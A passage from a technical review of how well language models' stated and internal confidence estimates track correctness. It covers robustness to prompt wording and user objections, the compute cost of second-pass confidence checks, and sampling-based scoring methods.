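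| | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The Brier scores look very low partly because each one compares the average of 50 ratings with the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, which removes the noise of single answers.

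The experiment shows that the model's internal states contained a better estimate than its stated number, and that steering can move the number to match. However, the better estimate came from a regression that Miao and Ungar trained on graded attempts. An engineer with that regression could display its output without steering the model, and Miao and Ungar didn't compare the two approaches. They also report no AUROC, and the confidence is about a problem the model has yet to attempt, not a finished answer.

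### Before and after the answer

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured how much answering a question improves a model's estimate of its own correctness. Each model estimated its chance of success, then answered, then estimated the probability that its answer was right. For five open models, Kale also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the internal state at the end of each confidence prompt, just before the model writes its number. The table gives the average AUROC for these five models on three kinds of question.

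| | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated before answering | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Number stated after answering | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Classifier, before answering | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Distilled predictor, before answering | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Classifier, after answering | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The stated number was only modestly better when models gave it after answering rather than before. Kale reports the largest gains in mathematics, but that result depends on one of the two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC there rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Its AUROC in logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70. GPT-5.4 gained between 0.01 and 0.04 on each kind of question, and the open models gained least in mathematics. Most changes for individual models are no larger than the variation between Kale's random splits of the data. The prompts also differed, since only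 the one before the answer told the model to think about how hard the problem was and how its attempt might fail.

The classifiers improve the ranking more than answering does. Even before the model answered, a classifier ranked its eventual answers at least as well as the confidence the model stated afterwards. So the information was present just where the model was about to write its confidence, but the stated number didn't reflect it.

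The distilled predictor in the table uses only the model's state before the answer, but Kale trained it to reproduce the post-answer classifier's output. It closed more than half of the AUROC gap between the pre-answer and post-answer classifiers. Much of what can be read from the state after the answer is therefore predictable from the question. Predictors trained on one kind of question didn't work reliably on another, which is evidence against a single general estimate of correctness. They may partly have learned which questions of a particular kind the model tends to get wrong.

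The gap can be much wider in a small model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B put nearly 98% of its ratings on trivia questions at the top of the scale. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the best classifier on its internal states reached 0.837. Cacioli then trained the model to state the share of ten sampled answers that had been right. This failed when the training set contained only questions whose most common answer was right, because such a set had hardly any examples of low confidence. Adding the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model then wrote 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

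### Can a model describe its own alternatives?

The summary account assumes that the alternatives in a reasoning trace reflect what the model might otherwise have answered. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *SelfReflect*. They wanted a model to describe its whole spread of answers in one response, for example by giving a 75% probability that Paris is the main city of France and mentioning Toulouse and Marseille as other possibilities.

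They score such a description s by comparing it with 50 sampled answers, a. They take another sampled answer, hide one of its words, w, and have a separate model predict the word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

$$score(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[W_1\bigl(p(w \mid q, s, r),\; p(w \mid q, a, r)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

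Here q is the question, r is the answer without the hidden word, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. One example hides the surname of Australia's first prime minister. Given the samples, the separate model assigns 0.78 to "Barton" and 0.18 to "Deakin". Given a description that puts Barton at 70%, it assigns 0.70 to "Barton" and 0.28 to "Deakin". The two predictions are close, so the description is fairly faithful.

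Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. The table gives scores for five of them in thousandths, where lower is better. DeepSeek-R1-32B is the model Podolak and Verma used.

| | Plain answer | Lists possibilities | Reasons, then lists | Summarizes ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
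| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96 | not tested | 108 | 91 |

A plain answer with no alternatives usually described the model's spread of answers better than a list did. The few exceptions among the 20 models were tiny. The plain answer has an advantage because on many questions all the samples agree, so no alternatives are needed. With Qwen2.5 72B, all the samples agreed on about half of the questions.

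When that model's sampled answers agreed, its reasoned description still listed several possibilities 67% of the time, compared with 85% when the answers differed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the sampled answers and the description as nearly independent. That is slightly too strong, but the description is clearly a poor guide to whether the model would give other answers.

Training didn't solve this either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good descriptions, and its score improved on the training questions but not on new ones. Feeding ten sampled answers back to the model worked for nearly all models. The second pass then has information that the first lacked, as in the multiple-choice method of Cao and colleagues.

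The score measures how faithfully descriptions reflect the model's own answers, not whether they are correct. The descriptions Qwen2.5 72B produced with reasoning included the right answer slightly more often than its plain answers did (74% against 71%), although they misrepresented the spread of its answers. A model could also estimate well whether one answer is right without being able to list the others, so these results don't refute the readout account.

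### Weighing the accounts

The evidence best supports the view that a model has an internal confidence estimate, which its stated number reflects poorly. This conflicts with Podolak and Verma's claim that a model has no readable estimate until it has reasoned. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 without any reasoning, and changing the stored signal changed the ratings. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that reasoning helps a model state confidence it would otherwise express poorly. The signal's growth along Magistral's reasoning trace is consistent with this.

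There is less evidence that the stated number only summarizes alternative answers. The alternatives a model lists often don't match the answers it would give, and Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked answers far better than agreement with three more samples. Three samples give only a coarse count, but a number that only summarized alternatives would be unlikely to beat that count by so much.

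Imitation probably affects how the model turns its estimate into a number. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced stated confidence back to the training examples that influenced it, and compared examples related to the content of the question and answer with examples that express confidence in general. The examples related to content didn't always have more influence, and their influence was no greater in larger models. It was greater on questions the model had answered correctly, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. *ADVICE* found that some models' ratings barely depend on the answer, which also fits imitation, but Gemma 3 27B's ratings clearly did depend on it.

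Classifier results also need some caution, because a classifier may rely on features of the internal state that the model doesn't use. The DeepMind experiments avoid this problem by changing the state and measuring the effect on stated confidence, but the evidence that the same signal tracks actual errors comes mainly from the follow-up by Kumaran and colleagues.

Learned falsehoods remain the hardest case. The DeepMind experiments used trivia, exam and mathematics questions. Miao and Ungar also steered confidence on TruthfulQA, but their calibration results cover only mathematics. The stored estimate may also be high for an answer such as "Sydney", and a better readout would then only report a wrong estimate more accurately. The classifiers of Cho and colleagues suggest that internal states contain some information about such errors, but P(True) did not extract it.

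## Does the estimate survive a change of wording or a user's objection?

If a model's stated confidence only loosely reflects its internal estimate, rewording the confidence question can change the number without changing the answer. This matters most when software acts on the number. Suppose a help desk sends customers every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and passes the rest to a person to check. The answer "Thomas Jefferson" scores 0.84 and goes to the customer. An engineer then changes "How likely is this answer to be correct?" to "How certain are you of this answer?", and the score drops to 0.77, so a person now has to check the same answer.

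If a new prompt shifts every confidence score by the same amount, moving the threshold restores the original selection, but this may not work if the prompt changes how the answers rank. Suppose a system sends answers that score at least 0.8, and five answers score 0.95, 0.84, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.60. It sends the first three. If a new prompt lowers every score by 0.07, the system sends only the first, but lowering the threshold to 0.73 brings back the other two. If the new scores are 0.79, 0.84, 0.66, 0.88 and 0.60, no threshold selects the original three, because the fourth answer now ranks above them all. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their second call, as described earlier, some answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

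### Rewording the prompt

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured such shifts in nine models, from OLMo 2 7B to GPT-4o, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, including TriviaQA and PopQA. For each question i, they computed the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence scores c that M versions of a prompt produced. Their robustness score is one minus the average over all N questions:

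$$robustness = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} SD(c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{iM})$$

The researchers asked the model to state its confidence in a separate second pass, after it had answered. They worded this request in seven ways, using different number scales, the words "probability", "certainty" and "confidence", or a list of phrases such as "almost certain". For the other signals, they varied the instruction that produced the answer, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words".

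A score that never changed would be perfectly robust but useless, so Xia and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives averages over the nine models, with the average SD in place of robustness.

| | Average SD under rewording | Sensitivity to the answer | AUROC |
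|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.629 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.084 | 0.194 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.229 | 0.774 |
| Likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.766 |
| Separately trained confidence model | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.489 |

Only stated confidence had its own question reworded, so the first column, where it looks like the least stable real signal, isn't a like-for-like comparison. When the researchers varied the answer instruction instead, the SD of stated confidence was 0.032, about half that of P(True). They never reworded the true-or-false question, so the study can't show that P(True) withstands rewording better. Phalod did reword it, and for one model on TruthfulQA, P(True) went from doing worse than averaged likelihood to doing slightly better.

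Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve to graded answers so that the scores match accuracy more closely. It reduced the standard deviation to about a fifth of its original value, but it also reduced sensitivity to less than a quarter. Much of the apparent robustness therefore comes from narrowing the range of scores, and any threshold would have to be adjusted to the new range.

Rewording the prompt can change the estimate for a single answer considerably. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 and its P(True) from 0.38 to 1.00. Its likelihood stayed between 0.80 and 1.00, so only likelihood would have led to the same decision every time at a threshold of 0.8. But a stable estimate can also be consistently wrong. A Mistral model wrongly answered that Nicole Scherzinger won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and its stated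 confidence was at least 0.80 under all seven wordings. Its P(True) varied more but never rose above 0.50, so applying the same threshold to P(True) would have meant withholding the answer every time.

Wording affects every signal, including likelihood, which doesn't require asking the model how confident it is. A second pass adds another prompt whose wording can vary.

### Do different prompts measure the same thing?

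Small shifts would be tolerable if all the prompts ranked answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions and five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

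Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating two formats as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

The numbers and choices also contradict each other directly. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance p of being right satisfies

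$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An answer with a 90% chance of being correct gains 0.7 points on average. The models gave a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but declined to answer 26.8% of those questions.

Measurement explains part of the low correlation. When 87% of the numbers lie between 90 and 100, their order may be mostly noise, and a binary choice can't have a rank correlation above about 0.87 with a score that has no ties. Neither effect explains a correlation near zero. However, the result comes from small models in one family, and larger models may be more consistent. In the study by Xia and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B's stated confidence was almost as unstable as random numbers, while GPT-4o's was much steadier.

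Three other studies found more agreement between prompts. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on PopQA had similar Brier scores and calibration errors across paraphrases and number scales. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), switching to a percentage question did not change the direction of miscalibration in any of the five models, and it changed the size by less than 0.10 in four of them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the ten components of Qwen2.5 3B that contribute most to inflated confidence in a second step. Six to eight of the ten remained in that group under each of three rewordings of the confidence question.

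These findings are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues, because rewording a request for a number is a milder change than replacing the number with a decision. Also, a Brier score or an average gap can stay the same while the order of individual answers by confidence changes, and this can change which answers pass a system's threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a low ECE can be misleading. On the 842 questions where they could compare all the signals, the recalibrated stated labels had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated labels mostly stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much like Model A's constant 0.6.

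### Whose answer is it?

One weakness is specific to the second pass, where the confidence estimate can depend on how the prompt presents the finished answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models the same answer either as their own earlier message or as part of the user's message. Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters assigned higher confidence to answers presented as their own. The table gives the average increase in percentage points, with a smaller test of GPT-5.2 in the last row.

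| | P(True) | Written percentage | Words such as "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| TruthfulQA, six models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

An MMLU answer that gets a P(True) of 0.70 when presented as the user's suggestion would get about 0.86 on average when presented as the model's own. That increase is enough to cross the threshold in the help-desk example.

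Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as user input. This takes no extra computation, and it lowered the average calibration error with all three ways of asking for confidence. On the MMLU test, however, any change that lowers confidence has an advantage, because the models rated all four options in turn and only a quarter of those are right. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the change helps to pick out wrong answers. The two percentage prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for some of the effect.

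Token probabilities show a similar bias when a model answers a second time. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then choose again. The second prompt either showed the first choice or replaced it with "xx". Showing the first choice raised its probability by 0.21. When the prompt hid the first choice and offered no advice, the model's confidence barely changed on average.

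The second prompt could also include advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma gives its choice a probability of 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} \approx 0.63$$

With the first choice hidden, Gemma's reaction to opposing advice was on average 2.58 times as large as it should be under this rule. In the example, that would lower the probability to about 0.37. Its reaction to supporting advice was only 1.1 times the correct size. The same model can therefore be overconfident in an answer presented as its own and still lower its confidence too much when someone disagrees.

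### What an objection does

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed several confidence signals through the same conversations. Qwen2.5 7B answered TriviaQA questions, then the user objected and proposed a plausible wrong answer. The model answered again, and Tran scored its new answer. The stated confidence appears to have come in the same response as the answer, while P(True) came from a second pass. The table covers the 195 questions for which the software could read a stated confidence both times. Its last row gives results for a classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal states from the first turn.

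| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |

Before the user objected, the model's stated confidence was almost uninformative, while the other three signals ranked answers well. After the objection, stated confidence ranked answers better than likelihood did. A researcher who measured only one signal could conclude that the objection improved the model's confidence estimates or made them much worse, depending on the signal.

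The ECE of stated confidence fell after the user's objection, but the model did not become better calibrated. It was underconfident at first, with an average confidence of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.59. After the objection, confidence fell to 0.10 and accuracy to 0.44, so the gap between the averages grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. ECE can still fall when an underconfident model becomes less accurate. For example, if a model always stated a confidence of 0.10, and a user's objections made it abandon enough right answers to lower its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.44, its ECE would fall from 0.49 to 0.34.

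Likelihood probably lost its value because the user's message contained the wrong answer, and a model can easily repeat words it has just read. According to Tran, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) also found that likelihood can rise when persuasion moves a model to a wrong answer. P(True), by contrast, fell by an average of 0.85 when the model had given up a right answer for a wrong one, compared with 0.17 when it had been wrong all along. The model often accepted the user's correction and then, in the second pass, rated it as probably false. This is a good reason to run a second pass after a user objects, although the evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

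Stated confidence also changed when the user supplied no evidence. When the user said the answer was correct and asked for it again, stated confidence fell by 0.10, while likelihood rose by 0.14 and P(True) hardly changed. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.85 would drop below the help desk's threshold because the customer agreed with it. This pattern was specific to Qwen2.5 7B. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, stated confidence rose after all four main kinds of follow-up message.

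A user's objection that proposed no other answer changed 71 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and only 12 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy from about 60% to 30%. A second pass that challenges the model and lets it revise its answer carries the same risk, which is a reason to keep the answer fixed while the model rates its confidence.

### The same conversation or a fresh one

A model's confidence might also drift when the user raises no objection. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, each model answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. In another, it answered the same question five times in separate sessions. The table shows how much stated confidence changed between the first and fifth answers.

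| | Same conversation | Separate sessions | Same conversation, factual questions only | Same conversation, open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.004 | 0.000 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.002 | 0.000 | +0.004 |

Only Claude's overall change was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from open-ended questions. Each model had just 15 questions in the conversation condition, five of each type. On factual questions, confidence was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

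Harshavardhan puts more weight on expected calibration error (ECE). Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second separate session, but was 0.333 at the end of the continuous conversation. Harshavardhan's interpretation is that calibration naturally improves when a model is asked a question again, and that a continuous conversation prevents this. That can't be right, because a fresh session contains no trace of the previous one. Apart from chance, the second session should be no better calibrated than the first, so the drop more likely comes from the grading or the tiny sample.

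The same doubt applies to GPT-5.2, whose ECE over the five turns was 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629. Its average confidence changed by less than 0.01 between the first turn and the last, so the rise in ECE must come mostly from changes in which answers were graded as correct. With 15 questions, regrading one answer changes accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, and the open-ended questions have no single right answer.

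The study therefore gives little reason to worry about drift on factual questions. For other kinds of questions, it provides little evidence that a fresh session fixes the problem. Its separate sessions also produced new answers instead of rating an existing one. The results on ownership better support using a fresh session, or at least presenting the answer as someone else's.

A fresh session loses any information in the conversation that bears on the answer. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence changes as such information accumulates, using games in which a model guesses a city or an object from a growing list of clues. Confidence should rise as the clues rule out alternatives, and they measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step and about 0 if it has no trend. For Llama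 3.1 8B on the city game, τ was −0.07 for stated confidence and 0.20 for P(True).

A different second-pass question, whether the clues are sufficient to make the guess the only possible answer, worked much better, with a τ of 0.69. It was also better at distinguishing real clues from filler, such as an exchange in which the user only confirms that a hint is valid. Its confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 35 points, compared with 67 for P(True). A fresh session couldn't make this judgement without the clues, so the software would have to copy them into the new prompt and leave out the model's earlier claims.

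## What does a second pass cost, and what else would the same compute buy?

The compute used by a second pass depends mostly on how much text the model generates. Copying the evidence from a conversation into a fresh prompt adds some compute, because the model must process it all again, but this takes less than generating text.

### Reading and writing

A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Prefills Are Equal* that the processor must load all the model's weights for each token it writes, so memory speed limits writing more than arithmetic speed does. *AlignedServe* (2026) attributes most of the cost of running a language model to the writing stage.

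More compute doesn't always mean a longer wait for the user. Ten samples generated in parallel use ten times the compute of one but take hardly any longer. A second pass can't start until the answer is finished, and any written reasoning adds to the wait because the model generates it one token at a time.

Suppose a question with its instructions takes 50 tokens and the answer takes 15. If a fresh session repeats both and adds a 35-token request for confidence, the model reads 100 tokens. The table ignores reading time and assumes 50 milliseconds per written token, one of the targets in *ConfluxServe* (2026), a study of serving software. It uses the September 2026 prices for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. On these assumptions, each original answer takes 0.75 seconds, and 1,000 of them cost $1.25.

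| | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra wait | Extra cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0 | 0 | none | $0 |
| P(True) | 100 | 1 | 0.05 s | $1.05 |
| Written number | 100 | 5 | 0.25 s | $1.25 |
| Reflective pass | 100 | 500 | 25 s | $26.00 |
| Ten samples | 500 | 150 | almost none | $12.50 |

Asking the model to write a confidence number doubles the cost of answering the question, while a reflective pass adds about 21 times the original cost. The reflective pass and the ten samples process similar numbers of tokens (600 and 650), but the reflective pass costs twice as much because the model writes most of its tokens rather than reading them. The ratios can stay the same with a cheaper model. They do for GPT-6 Sol, because OpenAI charges exactly a fifth as much for both reading and writing. Providers of closed reasoning models generally don't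 release token probabilities, so the first two rows of the table are hypothetical for those models.

The longer a model reasons before answering, the cheaper a short second pass is relative to the original answers and to extra samples. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 1,000 answers cost $51.25 and ten extra samples of each cost $512.50. A second pass that reads only each question and answer, and writes a number without further reasoning, still costs $1.25.

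### What stored context saves

While a model processes text, the software stores intermediate results for each token. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the software can reuse these results and process only the new tokens. With n stored tokens and m new ones, this reduces the work of comparing tokens with one another by a factor of about

$$\frac{(n+m)^2}{m(n+m)} = \frac{n+m}{m}$$

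In the example, a follow-up turn has 65 stored tokens and 35 new ones, so the factor is only 2.9. If the question is about a 20,000-token document, the factor is more than 500.

Storing a long document for reuse also saves money. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text for GPT-6 Astra and $1 per million to reuse it. Reading the 20,000-token document twice from scratch costs 40 cents, while storing it and reusing it once costs 27 cents.

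A fresh session can keep this saving if its prompt starts with the same document and puts the question, the answer and the request for confidence at the end, because the software can then reuse the results for the document. An engineer can therefore leave out the model's earlier claims, or present its answer as the user's, without processing the document again.

Some systems can't reuse all their earlier work. Many large providers use separate machines for reading and writing. In the standard design, the reading machines can't access the results stored on the writing machines, so they process the whole conversation again at each turn. Li and colleagues cite measurements on real chats in which this repeated work made up as much as 99% of the reading computation. Their system can send a follow-up to the machine that holds the stored results, which cut the wait for the first token of later turns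 by about 68%.

Processing extra prompt text can also slow down responses to other users. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B generating 200 answers at once on one processor, processing a new prompt from scratch slowed generation by about 48%, while a follow-up that reused stored results slowed it by about 2%.

### Measured running times

Token counts give only a rough idea of running time. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several confidence scores on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Computing the length-normalized likelihood added at most 0.13% to the time needed to produce the answers. P(True) added 7% to 40%, and generating five extra samples added about 180% to 460%.

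P(True) thus takes much less time than its token count suggests. In the worked example, it processes more tokens than the original answer (101 against 65) but writes only one of them. The price list makes P(True) look more expensive than it probably is on a developer's own hardware, because the list charges only five times as much for writing a token as for reading one.

The table shows what the extra time bought for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model in the test.

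| | TriviaQA: extra time | TriviaQA: AUROC | Natural Questions: extra time | Natural Questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.05% | 0.881 | 0.02% | 0.708 |
| Token clustering | 6% | 0.900 | 2% | 0.798 |
| P(True) | 32% | 0.869 | 10% | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy, five extra samples | 420% | 0.832 | 289% | 0.779 |

P(True) beat length-normalized likelihood on Natural Questions, but the plain product of token probabilities beat both, with an AUROC of 0.748. So for this model, the second pass took longer and ranked answers worse than a score that was already available. With the smaller and older Llama 2 7B, P(True) was close to chance on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.533, while length-normalized likelihood reached 0.868.

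The study proposes token clustering, which corrects for synonyms without generating more text. Before any questions arrive, the software sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups of tokens with similar internal representations, which takes about half an hour for the largest model. Then, at each step of an answer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the one the model wrote. If "television" has probability 0.5 and "TV" has 0.3, that step counts as 0.8. It also includes tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, such as "tele" for "television". It then multiplies the totals for all the steps. It does not group numerals, since 1961 and 1969 may have similar representations but are different answers.

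### The first word of the answer

Another cheap score uses only the point at which the model commits itself to an answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang have the model write one answer, always choosing the most probable token. They skip punctuation and introductory text such as "Answer:" and find the first token with real content. They then take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 and compute

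$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

The score φ is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, and an even split among ten gives 0.5. The score can rank answers, but it isn't a probability of being right. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Sydney" and "Canberra" would be right about half the time but would score 0.85.

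Gabriel and Wang tested the first-token score on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement among ten samples grouped by meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. The score ranked answers better than agreement did in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so the safest conclusion is that the two performed about equally. Agreement requires eleven generations (the original answer and ten samples) and a separate model to group the samples, while the first-token score requires one generation.

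The two scores also have an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token score alone. For short factual answers, ten samples seem to add little information beyond the model's probabilities.

However, Gabriel and Wang didn't test answer likelihood or P(True), which would be an important comparison. Likelihood takes just as little compute and uses the whole answer, which could matter when possible answers start with the same word. For example, a model asked to name a president may split its probability between John Adams and John Tyler but give "John" a high probability, so the first token's probability wouldn't reflect the uncertainty.

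Neither score works well on falsehoods that the model gives every time, and drawing more samples is a poor way to look for them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement over ten samples barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the model's final-layer probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. This makes sense because answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 will both usually produce ten identical samples, although the probabilities still differ.

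### One more sample

Sampling takes more compute with reasoning models because each sample needs its own long reasoning trace. For about the same number of tokens, sampling ten short answers from DeepSeek-R1-32B ranked its answers better than a confidence stated after reasoning, but short answers lose the accuracy that reasoning adds. Del and colleagues therefore tested how few samples with full reasoning are enough, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. They drew up to eight samples per question, each with an answer and a stated confidence.

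Their combined score uses the most common answer, with ties broken at random. If A is the share of samples that gave this answer and V is the average confidence stated in those samples, then

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

Suppose two samples both give 42, with 90% and 80% confidence. Then A is 1, V is 0.85 and C is 0.925. If the second sample gives 36 instead and the tie-break selects 42, A is 0.5, V is 0.90 and C is 0.70. Since models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, nearly every pair that agrees will score higher than every pair that disagrees. Stated confidence mainly affects the ranking within each group. This probably explains why changing the weights had little effect, as long as neither weight was close to zero.

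The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

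Two samples with the combined score did better than eight samples with either signal alone. More accurate answers can't explain the improvement over one sample, because the system picks at random when two samples disagree, which leaves its expected accuracy unchanged.

The 12.9-point gain in mathematics is an average that weights three datasets equally, though one of them, AIME, has only 60 problems. AUROC rose by 23 points on AIME, but by only 7 and 9 points on the other two, which have more than 1,300 problems each. The typical gain in mathematics is therefore probably closer to the 6.4 points in the other subjects.

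Del and colleagues also used the extra call for a second pass, in which the model read its full reasoning trace and rated the answer, using up to 60,000 more tokens. They compared three versions of the rating prompt with three ways of asking for confidence in the same response as the answer. The best AUROCs on a selection of the tasks were as follows.

| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
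|---|---|---|---|
| Best same-response prompt | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.714 |
| Best second pass over the trace | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.718 |

The second pass made almost no difference, and a prompt that had the model look for hedging words in the trace did worst in every subject. So if a developer has enough compute for one more long call to a reasoning model, having the model answer the question again is the better use of it. A short second pass without reasoning could still help, since it uses far less compute and the study didn't test it.

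### Rating the wrong answers too

Del and colleagues combined agreement with the confidence that the model stated while answering. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) combine agreement with a second pass instead. Their method, DINCO, tries to correct for a model's tendency to accept whatever claim it reads.

First, the model answers the question. The software then collects other plausible answers, called distractors, by following several high-probability continuations at once instead of drawing them at random. In separate calls, the model judges whether each answer is right, and the software computes P(True) for each. If the model accepts several answers that exclude one another, its confidence in the original answer deserves less weight. The software therefore divides by the total:

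$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j\,u_j\,d_j\Bigr), \qquad \text{DINCO} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{f_0}{\beta}$$

Here f₀ is P(True) for the original answer, f_j is P(True) for distractor j, and A is sampling agreement. A small natural language inference model computes the weights u_j and d_j. The weight u_j is about one half if distractor j means the same thing as one other distractor, so that the pair counts once. The weight d_j is near zero if distractor j doesn't contradict the original answer.

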